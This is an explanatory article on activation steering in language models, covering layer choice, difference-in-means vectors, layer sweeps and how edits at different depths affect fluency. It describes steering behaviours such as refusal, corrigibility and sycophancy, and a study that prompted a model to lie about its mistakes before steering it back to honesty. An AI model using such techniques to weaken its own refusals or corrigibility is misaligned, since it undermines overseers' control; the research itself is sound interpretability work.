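# Choosing which layers to edit when steering a language model, and why late-layer edits can harm fluency

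## What is a layer-wise intervention?

A layer-wise intervention changes a language model's activations at one or more chosen layers while the model runs. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and activations are the vectors of numbers it passes through a stack of layers to choose each token. The intervention leaves the trained weights unchanged, so an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next. Researchers use these interventions mainly for steering, which means making a behaviour such as refusal, flattery or a cheerful tone more or less likely.

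*Implementing activation steering*, a beginner's guide on the forum LessWrong, describes the method in three steps: picking a layer, computing a vector, and adding the vector to the activations as the model runs. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) points out that far less research has gone into picking the layer than into computing the vector, even though steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all.

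### From a token to a prediction

A language model given the prompt "The capital of France is" splits it into tokens and looks up a stored vector for each one, called the token's embedding. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes adding a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At this stage, the vector for "is" contains no information about France.

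Each layer has two parts. The attention block gathers information from the current position and the positions before it, which is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream and leave what was there in place. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) writes the update at layer l as

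$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where a is the attention block's output and m the MLP block's. Each block works on a normalised (rescaled) copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps its size.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model uses these probabilities to pick a token, such as "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

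Every block adds its output to the same vector, so *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) can write a token's final logit as a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each attention and MLP block, each multiplied by that token's column of the unembedding. Adding a vector at layer 10 adds one more term to this sum. It also changes the inputs to layer 11 and every layer after it, which changes their outputs. The edit therefore affects the logits both directly and through the later layers, and the choice of layer determines how many later layers there are.

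### The basic edit

The standard edit is a single addition:

$$h^{l} \leftarrow h^{l} + \alpha v^{l}$$

Here h is the residual stream at layer l, v is the steering vector, and alpha is the steering strength. A positive alpha pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative alpha pushes it away.

The usual way to obtain v is difference-in-means, which starts from contrastive pairs: two inputs that match except that one shows the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One of these tells the model that its developers would like it to speak in more slang, and asks whether it consents; answer A is yes and answer B is no. For a vector towards corrigibility, meaning acceptance of such changes, they ran the model on the question followed by each letter in turn and recorded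 the activations at the letter. Over N pairs the vector is

$$v^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

with a⁺ the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and a⁻ the activation for the other. The wording of the question is the same on both sides, so most of its influence cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise that remains. The letter itself does not cancel within a pair. If the target answer were always A, the vector would partly encode the letter A.

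A residual stream with two numbers in place of thousands is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three invented pairs give these activations at some layer:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Mean | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2) at the model's last layer, and ignore the final normalisation. Suppose also that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", whose logits are the first and second numbers of the activation. Without steering, "yes" has a probability of 27%. With alpha at 1, the activation becomes (3, 3) and the two tokens are equally likely. With alpha at 2, it becomes (5, 4) and the probability of "yes" rises to 73%. If there were twenty more layers above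 the edit, each would compute on the shifted vector and add something new, so we would have to run the model to find the result.

In real models, the vector v is different at every layer. Researchers who compare layers usually recompute v for each one, so they change both the vector and the layer they edit.

Adding a fixed vector partway through a model's computation can steer its output without turning it into garbage. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much better support for the weak form of the hypothesis (some concepts are linear) than for the strong form (all of them are). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023)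 compared a vector contrasting anger with calm to a random vector of the same length, adding each to GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. The random vector barely changed the text, although it shifted the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. This suggests that the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

### Removing a direction, and choosing where in the text to act

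Addition moves every input by the same amount, however much of the concept the input already contained. A researcher who wants the concept gone can project it out instead. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, list this operation beside addition:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}\, v$$

The fraction measures how much of v the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that much. In the two-number example, the activation (1, 2) contains 0.8 of the vector (2, 1), so removal gives (−0.6, 1.2), which has no component along v. Subtracting the whole vector would give (−1, 1), which has a negative component along v and so points away from the behaviour. The amount removed depends on the input, and applying removal a second time changes nothing. Removal cannot push a model towards a behaviour, though, and most steering work uses addition.

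Each token position has its own residual stream, so an edit needs a position in the text as well as a layer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Turner and colleagues add theirs only at the first few positions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) allows a different strength at each position, on the grounds that a written instruction also affects some tokens more than others. An edit at one early position can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers after the edit, so an edit at the last layer cannot reach them. In the middle of a network, editing one position is often enough. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters tried to make GPT-2 reproduce given sentences. They scored 99.8 out of 100 on a word-overlap measure when they edited only the first step of generation,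 and 100 when they edited every step.

Turner and colleagues report in their appendix that modifying "the very last residual stream" reliably breaks the syntax of the output. They mean the stream at the last token position of the prompt, so this result is not evidence about the last layer.

### Where the methods came from

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani and colleagues, who used gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find a separate vector for each sentence they wanted the model to produce. The search succeeded when they added the vector in the middle layers and failed when they added it at either end of the network.

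The methods now in common use date from 2023. In June, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues) edited the outputs of a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, and repeated the shift at every generated token. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In August, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no search. They subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the residual stream. In their example, adding the "Love" activations alone did not work. In October, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a wider programme for both reading concepts from activations and controlling them. Contrastive activation addition,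 which Panickssery and colleagues published in December 2023 and revised in 2024, replaced the single pair of prompts with a dataset of pairs, averaged the differences in their activations, and moved the tests to Llama 2 Chat. Nguyen and colleagues describe this averaging recipe as the dominant one.

### Probes, the logit lens and measures of text quality

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from one layer's activations. Li and colleagues trained one probe per attention head on four fifths of their labelled examples and measured each probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations, but Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

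The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer's output to show which tokens already rank high there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 for GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it works poorly on several other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

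Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. To check fluency, researchers usually have a separate, unsteered model score the steered text. For example, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, used GPT-2-medium to score 200-token explanations. A low score doesn't prove that the text is well written, because an endlessly repeated phrase is also very predictable. Researchers also use perplexity to test whether a steering vector works, which is separate from whether the model's output is fluent. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector lowered the steered model's own perplexity on existing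 sentences about weddings to 0.875 times its normal value.

Judge-scored coherence is a grade that another language model gives the output on a written scale. The judge can detect contradictions and loops that perplexity misses, but its grades depend on the model used and the wording of its instructions. Coherence also has to be graded separately from behaviour, because a text can show the behaviour strongly and still be unreadable. Panickssery and colleagues ran into this problem at large steering strengths, where both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse, so they restricted the range of strengths.

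### Why choosing a layer is expensive

In one test, Nguyen and colleagues steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a vector for conscientiousness. Steering at early layers changed almost nothing, steering at layer 15 improved the score, and steering at some other layers lowered it below the unsteered model's score. The steering equation doesn't predict this pattern. The direct way to find a good layer is a layer sweep, which means steering at each candidate layer in turn and measuring the result.

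The strength has to vary too, because a layer that looks useless at one strength may work at another. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour on each model. Across five behaviours and three models, that came to 1,650 runs, even though they skipped the first ten layers because of earlier findings. Each run takes little compute with multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to produce a letter. With free text, each run requires generating full answers and having a person or a model grade them.

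The number of layers edited together is the layer budget, K, and the number of possible subsets grows quickly as K increases. A model with 32 layers has 32 subsets when K is 1, 496 when K is 2, 4,960 when K is 3, and 201,376 when K is 5. Testing every three-layer subset at five strengths would take 24,800 runs. Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all the three-layer subsets as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, and treated searching beyond three layers this way as infeasible.

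## At what depth does a single intervention work best?

In layer sweeps, a single edit usually works best between about a third and 70% of the way through the model. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers. Layer 13 has a relative depth of 0.41 in a 32-layer model and 0.27 in a 48-layer one. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer between two papers may only reflect the numbering.

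### The early sweeps

Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 reproduce sentences almost perfectly by adding vectors at layers 6 and 7 of the smallest version of the model, which has 12 layers. Vectors added to the embeddings, before the first layer, scored 34 out of 100 for reproduction accuracy, and vectors added just before the unembedding scored 6.7.

Subramani and colleagues ran a separate search for each location, so steering failed at both ends of the network even with vectors found for those locations. It fails near the output because a fixed vector added just before the unembedding changes each token's logit by the same amount at every step. To write "the desserts were very bland", the model needs a push towards "the" at the first step and towards "desserts" at the second, but a fixed vector added there gives the same push at both. When the vector is added in the middle, the later layers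 can combine it with the words written so far and produce a different push each time. Subramani and colleagues similarly suggest that the model has very little capacity left after a vector is added near the output. They suspect that steering fails at the embeddings because these contain only low-level information.

Later work on steering behaviours often starts from a layer sweep by Panickssery and colleagues. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, which has 32 layers, and the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 40, on seven behaviours including flattery, refusal and corrigibility. At each layer they added that layer's own vector with a strength of 1 and then −1, and measured the effect on 50 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour. Steering had the largest effect around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The effect peaked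 at similar layers for all seven behaviours, which made it look as though each model had one good depth for steering any behaviour.

In this sweep, Panickssery and colleagues used the same strength at every layer, but they acknowledge that different layers might need different strengths, which could change the ranking. They also chose the layer with multiple-choice questions and then kept it for free text, so the sweep doesn't show which layer is best for writing.

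### Why the middle might work best

The usual explanation is that the model has not yet formed the targeted concept in the early layers, and that after a late edit, too few layers remain to act on the change.

Panickssery and colleagues plotted each layer's activations in two dimensions to see whether answers showing a behaviour separated from answers without it. The two groups began to separate about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, they were mixed at layer 9 and separate at layer 10. A difference-in-means vector from layer 5 would therefore probably contain little information about refusal.

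That explains why a vector computed at an early layer is poor, but an early layer might still be a good place to add a better one. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by taking the vectors from layer 13 and adding them at other layers. At some earlier layers, the effect was larger than at layer 13. So an edit can work before the model has formed the concept, if the vector comes from a layer where the concept exists. Some of this advantage may come from the vector's relative size, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and the same vector is a proportionally bigger change early on.

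In the same experiment, the effect of the layer-13 vectors dropped steeply around layer 17. About fifteen of the 32 layers still lay ahead, so the usual explanation, that late edits leave the model too little computation, doesn't fit well. Panickssery and colleagues suggest instead that the model had already used the relevant information by then, so changing it had less effect. The growth of the residual stream would also weaken a fixed vector at later layers, but probably more gradually than this.

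The multiple-choice format could be responsible too. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, applied the logit lens to models answering TruthfulQA questions. Correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities in the early layers, and both probabilities began to rise sharply at the same layer. If Llama 2's answer letter is fixed by around layer 17, a later edit comes too late to affect a score based only on that letter, though it might still change a long written answer.

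Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) found a later peak in a more recent sweep, reported in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. They steered DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a 30-layer model, to answer multiple-choice questions more accurately. Accuracy rose most when they steered at layers 17 to 21. It fell below the unsteered model's accuracy at layers 0 to 6, and the benefit shrank slightly in the final layers. They give the usual explanation, that the middle layers have the most developed abstract representations and the output can still be changed there.

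The second half of that explanation can't apply to CORAL, because CORAL doesn't edit the residual stream. It runs the model once for each answer option and averages one layer's activations over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts the error in the model's probability for that option, meaning the gap between that probability and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. CORAL adds the predicted error to the probability:

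$$p'_j \propto \max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde{r}_j,\ 0)$$

Here p is the model's probability for option j, r̃ is the predicted error minus its average over all options, and gamma is the strength of the correction. The correction comes after the last layer, whichever layer the network reads, so the number of remaining layers makes no difference. The sweep therefore shows which layer is best for predicting whether an answer is right. Predictions from the first few layers work badly, presumably because they add noise to the probabilities, and predictions from near the output still work fairly well.

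The evidence therefore supports the first part of the usual explanation for where to compute a vector, but not for where to add it. None of these studies tested the second part by varying only the number of layers remaining after the edit. Subramani and colleagues come closest, because they tested an edit just before the unembedding, where no layers remain.

### Where a prompt shifts the activations

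Another way to look for a good layer is to examine how a model's activations change when a prompt steers it. *Steer Like the LLM* does this for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in three models. The model first writes a response under an instruction to show the trait. It then processes that response twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. The difference between the two sets of activations at each layer is the total shift the instruction has caused up to that layer.

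The paper also measures the local shift, the part that a single layer adds by reading the instruction directly. The researchers give the layer activations that the instruction has already shifted, but replace those at the instruction's own tokens with unsteered ones, so the layer can no longer read the instruction. The local shift is the difference between the layer's output in this condition and its normal output.

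In the two Llama models, the local shifts dip in the early-to-middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they fluctuate but trend downward. In all three models, some layers that add almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question sit between layers that add much more. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer chosen for steering was either the last one with a strong local shift or the one right after it. The total shift also begins to level off around that layer.

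One plausible explanation for the match is that a middle layer works best because the model has finished processing its instructions by then. Suppose an instruction changes the activations at layers 8, 12 and 16 and hardly at all afterwards. A single edit at layer 16 could then reproduce the combined effect of all three changes. An edit at layer 8 would have to compensate for the missing changes at layers 12 and 16, and an edit at layer 25 would come after nine layers had already computed without the shift.

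But the figure of 8 out of 9 overstates the evidence. *Steer Like the LLM* credits its steering layers to *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, but that study didn't test Llama-3.2-3B, which supplies three of the nine combinations. For that model, *Steer Like the LLM* simply uses layer 16. That leaves six combinations with an independently chosen layer, and at least five of them matched. Within each model, the curves were also very similar for all three traits, so these six amount to little more than two separate observations. The match also depends on how one reads the curves, because the shifts increase in absolute size in later layers and the appendix sets no threshold for a strong one.

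The researchers also measured how later layers change an edit. They took the difference between the shift caused by a single-layer edit and the shift caused by the instruction, and divided it by the size of the instruction's shift. A score of 1 means that the steered activations are as far from the instructed ones as the unsteered activations are. When they steered Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy at layer 16, the score rose above 1 at that layer and fell below 1 in later layers. The edit began as a push of the same size at every token, but by layer 26 its strength had started to vary between tokens much as the instruction's did. Other models and traits behaved similarly. This supports the idea that an edit benefits from having layers after it, although the researchers didn't repeat the measurement with edits at different depths.

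### Where the middle is not best

*Persona Vectors* steered broad character traits. *Steer Like the LLM* also lists the best layers for narrower instructions, such as answering in Hindi or avoiding commas, as found in earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the best layer for 15 of the 26 instruction types was 21, exactly halfway. The others range from layer 9, for writing a given number of bullet points, to layer 39, for highlighting a given number of sections. For writing entirely in capitals, the best layer was 27 out of 32 in Phi-3-mini and 29 out of 32 in Mistral-7B. Capitalization depends on which tokens the model picks, so it makes sense that a late edit can control it. But in Gemma-2-2B the best layer for the same instruction was 12 out of 26, so the type of instruction alone doesn't determine the best depth.

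Wang and Koehn (2026) report the most striking exception in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*. They wanted to improve the reasoning of Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, in languages other than English. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each language, they picked the three features that differed most between that language and the average of the others, turned them into a steering vector, and added it once, at the last token of the prompt.

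Wang and Koehn tested every layer on XCOPA, a benchmark that asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Across nine languages, layer 6 raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points on average, and layer 47, the last layer, raised it by 13.4. The half-point gap means little because, for each layer and language, they tried up to 26 steering strengths on 100 questions and reported the best result on those same questions, which favours lucky settings. They tested only layer 47 on new questions, where the gain was 11.3 points.

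The result at layer 47 seems to contradict the usual explanation, since no layers remain to act on the change. But the model only has to choose between the letters A and B, and an edit after the last layer can affect that choice in just one way. In the notation of the steering equation, with u as the unembedding column for each letter, the lead of A over B is

$$(u_A - u_B)\cdot(h + \alpha v) = (u_A - u_B)\cdot h + \alpha\,(u_A - u_B)\cdot v$$

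The final normalisation rescales both letters' scores by the same positive number, so it can't change which letter scores higher. (Its fixed weights can be treated as part of u.) Only the first term depends on the question, because Wang and Koehn use the same vector and strength for every question in a language.

An invented example shows how this can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model scores A above B by 4, 3, 1 and 1 on four questions whose correct answers are A, A, B and B. It answers A every time and gets half of them right. An edit that lowers A's lead by 2 changes the leads to 2, 1, −1 and −1, so the model gets all four right. The edit cancels the model's preference for the letter A without improving its understanding of the questions.

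The gain at layer 47 must come from a correction of this kind. The unsteered model scored 54.5% on the new questions, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which left plenty of room for such a correction. Any other vector with the same effect on A and B would have worked equally well. None of the seven strategies that Wang and Koehn compare corrects a letter preference directly, so the sweep is weak evidence that edits at the last layer can improve reasoning. It also doesn't measure how those edits affect written text.

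The gain at layer 6 is harder to dismiss, because 41 layers process the edit before the model answers. It may also be a corrected letter preference, but the formula above can't show that. If the gain is real, it fits reasonably well with what is known about early layers. A model can often identify the language of a text from its individual words, so this concept might form much earlier than refusal or flattery.

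Da Silva and colleagues studied how well steering carries over from one model to another. They tested two kinds of vector meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from such a prompt, and it replaces the activation at the same layer in a prompt without examples. The tests covered 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation, and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried every layer in each model and compared the accuracy with what the model achieved with five worked examples.

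Even at the best layer, function vectors with the original method's default settings recovered more than half of the five-example accuracy in 47% of the combinations of model and task. Also searching over the intervention's strength and the number of attention heads raised this to 76%. Task vectors passed the same threshold at their best layer in 69% of combinations.

Among the combinations that responded, the best layers varied widely with the model and the task. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a pattern in the models' designs, including layer count, attention head count and vocabulary size, and found none. Function and task vectors serve a different purpose from vectors for refusal or flattery, so the failure rates may not apply to those. Still, the study covers far more models than any of the sweeps above, and it gives little reason to expect that a layer number that works in one model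 will work in another.

### What "use the middle layers" is worth

The sweeps and steering layers are easier to compare side by side. The relative depths are approximate because of the differences in numbering.

| Source | Model (layers) | Task | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | GPT-2 (12) | Reproducing sentences | 6 and 7 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | Seven behaviours, multiple choice | 13 | 0.41 |
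| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat (40) | Seven behaviours, multiple choice | 14 or 15 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Miao and colleagues | DeepSeek-7B-Chat (30) | Correct answers, multiple choice (no edit to activations) | 17–21 | 0.57–0.70 |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Three character traits | 16 | 0.50 |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Three character traits | 16 or 20 | 0.57–0.71 |
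| *Steer Like the LLM* | Gemma-2-9B (42) | 26 instruction types | 9–39, most often 21 | 0.21–0.93 |
| Wang and Koehn | Gemma-3-12B (48) | Choosing between two answers in nine languages | 6 and 47 | 0.13 and 0.98 |

For broad behaviours and character traits, the best layers all fall between 0.35 and 0.71 of the model's depth, or roughly layers 11 to 22 in a 32-layer model. A sweep that starts with this range tests 12 layers instead of 32 and would probably include the best layer or one close to it.

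The range is too wide to replace a sweep over layers. In Panickssery and colleagues' test, steering one or two layers away from the best one worked nearly as well. Task vectors were much more sensitive to the choice of layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that they often performed well at the best layer but poorly on average across layers, so someone who tried only the exact middle layer of an unfamiliar model could easily conclude that steering doesn't work in that model.

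Of the sweeps in the table that edited activations to change a behaviour or skill, Wang and Koehn's tuned the strength separately at every layer and found no single peak in the middle. Their letter-choice task may be the reason, but part of the advantage of middle layers in other sweeps could come from using the same strength at every layer. A few early and late layers are also worth trying when the target is a surface property, such as the language of the text or the use of capitals. If a late layer works best on multiple-choice questions, it still needs testing on written answers before use.

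## Do late-layer interventions damage fluency more than earlier ones?

There is no good evidence that late-layer interventions generally damage fluency more than earlier ones. Few studies have measured text quality after steering at several depths, and their results conflict. In one, edits at an early layer did the most damage, while in another, depth made little difference. In a third, strong edits badly degraded the text when applied beyond a certain layer in the first half of the model. The studies set steering strength in different ways, which could explain some of the disagreement.

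### Three ways for an edit to fail

The sweeps described so far mostly tested whether an edit changed the model's answers. A late edit that fails this test may still leave the text readable. An edit can have no effect, produce fluent text with the wrong content, or reduce the text to loops or nonsense, and only the last is a loss of fluency.

In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) got both wrong content and broken text by steering at the same layer. They asked Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of the first Harry Potter book while adding sparse autoencoder features at layer 20. When they added a feature for San Francisco, the model wrote about a chilly morning there. When they added a feature for distressing situations at a higher strength, it repeated words such as "things", "weather" and "pain" without forming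 sentences.

Fluency measures can miss factual errors in readable text. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, give the example of a steered model that wrote a readable list of the original thirteen American colonies but included Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi. These measures can also make an ineffective edit look successful. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested a layer-selection method that kept perplexity flat however many layers they edited, but only because it steered the model too weakly.

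### Text quality at different depths

Suri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the claim. They ran 100 tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with a randomly chosen layer (9, 20 or 31), feature and strength (between −100 and 100). In each test, the model paraphrased 50 sentences from news articles. They compared the paraphrases with reference sentences using BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, and METEOR, which counts matching words and synonyms and takes word order into account. They also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's.

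| Steered layer | Relative depth | BERTScore (higher is better) | METEOR (higher is better) | Perplexity ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.166 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.798 |
| 31 | 0.74 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.791 |

Perplexity, BERTScore and METEOR all improve as the edit moves later, but perplexity is practically the same at layers 20 and 31. BERTScore and METEOR keep improving, but they measure closeness to a reference sentence, so a fluent sentence about San Francisco would also score badly if it differed from the reference. The sample outputs are better evidence of whether the text is broken. At high strengths, edits at layer 9 often produced nonsense, while edits at later layers still gave meaningful answers.

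Suri and colleagues also gave the steered model five tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Steering strengths below 25 made little difference at any layer. Above 50, edits at layer 9 lowered the scores, sometimes almost to zero. Edits at layer 20 lowered them on date calculations, logical deduction and sarcasm detection, but not on true-or-false logic or general-knowledge questions. Edits at layer 31 left all five scores close to normal.

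The experiment has two main weaknesses. Each layer got only about 33 of the 100 runs, with different features and strengths, so some of the gap between layers could be due to chance. About ten more layers follow layer 31, so the results don't show what happens when an edit is close to the output.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, found much less difference between depths. They made two models less toxic by subtracting sparse-autoencoder features linked to profanity and insults. They edited layer 5 or 10 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, and layer 10 or 20 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. They varied the strength from 0.5 to 2.5 times each feature's largest activation on the autoencoder's training data. The models wrote 20-token continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations from 0 to 2.

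In GPT-2, steering at either layer left the text as fluent as normal at a strength of 0.5 and made almost all of it unreadable from 1.5 upwards. In Gemma, fluency stayed roughly constant at both layers and at every strength when Goyal and colleagues applied the edit to all tokens. They report one exception. A variant that steers only if the text activates a toxic feature produced noticeably more broken text at layer 20 and a strength of 2.5. This variant also picks its feature separately for each prompt, so the layer may not be the cause.

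In Gemma, edits at the two layers reduced toxicity about equally well. At a strength of 2.5, the average toxicity score fell to about 0.11 at either layer, so the late edit preserved fluency while still having an effect. The toxicity scores for GPT-2 are much less informative, because unreadable text contains few insults. Edits at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all of that text was unreadable.

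Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of worse text at later layers in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, to lie about its mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion at each layer in turn, with strengths from 1 to 5. A strength of 1 moved the activations by the average distance between good and bad responses at that layer. Another language model gave separate ratings from 0 to 100 for coherence and for honesty or compassion.

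Herbster and colleagues found that compassion steering worked best at layer 29 with a strength of 2, where it raised compassion from 25 to 78 and lowered coherence only from 88 to 87. Beyond layer 30, high strengths reduced coherence severely, though they describe this drop only for compassion. Honesty steering worked best at layer 26 with a strength of 4, where it raised honesty from 24 to 75 and lowered coherence from 94 to 89.

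Layer 30 of 80 is a relative depth of 0.38, which is within the range where the best layers fell in most of the previous section's sweeps. The result therefore provides little evidence about edits near the output. It shows that for one trait in one model, strong edits became much riskier just past the best layer. Herbster and colleagues also report that the traits responded poorly to edits at the earliest and latest layers. A low compassion score at those layers could mean that the edit had no effect or that it broke the text, and the coherence score is needed to tell which.

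### The same vector is a bigger push in an early layer

The main difficulty in comparing depths is that the residual stream grows. The length of a vector is called its norm. When a block adds its output a to the stream x, the new norm follows from

$$\lVert x + a \rVert^{2} = \lVert x \rVert^{2} + \lVert a \rVert^{2} + 2\,x \cdot a$$

The norm increases unless a points against x strongly enough that the last term outweighs the one before it. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured the norm at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It rose quickly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose steeply again near the output.

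Suppose the residual stream has a norm of 20 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, and a researcher adds a vector of norm 10 at each. The vector is 50% of the stream's norm at the early layer and 5% at the late layer. This proportion matters because each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as its input. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the early edit turns the activation by about 27 degrees and the late edit by about 3 degrees. The late edit would need a vector of norm 100 to match the early one.

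Comparing layers with one fixed vector makes late edits look gentler than they would at matched strength. Goyal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scaling each edit to the feature's largest activation. Features usually have larger activations at layers where the residual stream vector is longer, because their contributions have to add up to that vector.

Suri and colleagues give a formula with the same kind of scaling, but their numbers don't fit it well. Under the formula, a strength of 50 would mean 50 times the feature's largest activation, or twenty times the strongest edit that Goyal and colleagues tried. The model could still write a normal sentence about San Francisco at that strength, so the real scaling was probably much weaker than the formula implies. If the edits had similar norms at all three layers, layer 9 may have done worst because the edit there was proportionally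 the largest. Suri and colleagues instead argue that disturbing early layers does more harm because those layers handle grammar and other basic patterns. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

For Herbster and colleagues, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Their edits grow with the distance between compassionate and dismissive responses. If that distance grows faster than the residual stream as the model forms the concept, the same strength produces a proportionally larger edit at later layers. The drop in coherence beyond layer 30 could then be partly due to these larger edits. Checking this requires the distance as a share of the residual norm at each layer.

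When Nelwan and Wicaksono added vectors at the same strength in each edited layer, perplexity rose steeply for their strongest selection methods once they edited three or more layers. When they lowered the strength so that the total size of the edits stayed roughly constant, perplexity stayed flat. The damage came from the total size of the edits rather than the number of layers.

### Three fairer comparisons

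The simplest remedy is to give every edit the same relative norm. The researcher runs the model on some ordinary prompts, records the average residual norm at each layer, and scales each vector to, say, 10% of its layer's average. This removes the bias in the invented example, but it doesn't make the edits equally effective, because their directions still differ. The average may also fit individual tokens poorly in the early layers, where Dang and Ngo found that norms varied a lot.

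A second approach is to match the effect on behaviour. At each layer, the researcher raises the strength until the model reaches a set target, such as a compassion rating of 70, and then compares coherence. This is the most useful comparison for choosing a layer because it shows how much fluency is lost at each one for the same change in behaviour. Some layers may not reach the target at any strength and are excluded as ineffective. The rating also has to distinguish the behaviour from broken text. For example, Suri and colleagues found that strong steering at any of the three layers stopped the model from reciting the openings of novels, but a model that writes nonsense would also stop reciting them.

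Herbster and colleagues reversed this approach to choose their settings. They picked the setting that produced the strongest trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a benevolent prompt. Applying this rule separately at each layer would show how much steering each layer allows before coherence drops too far.

The third option is to match the change in the model's next-token probabilities. A standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

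$$D = \sum_{t} p'(t)\,\log\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

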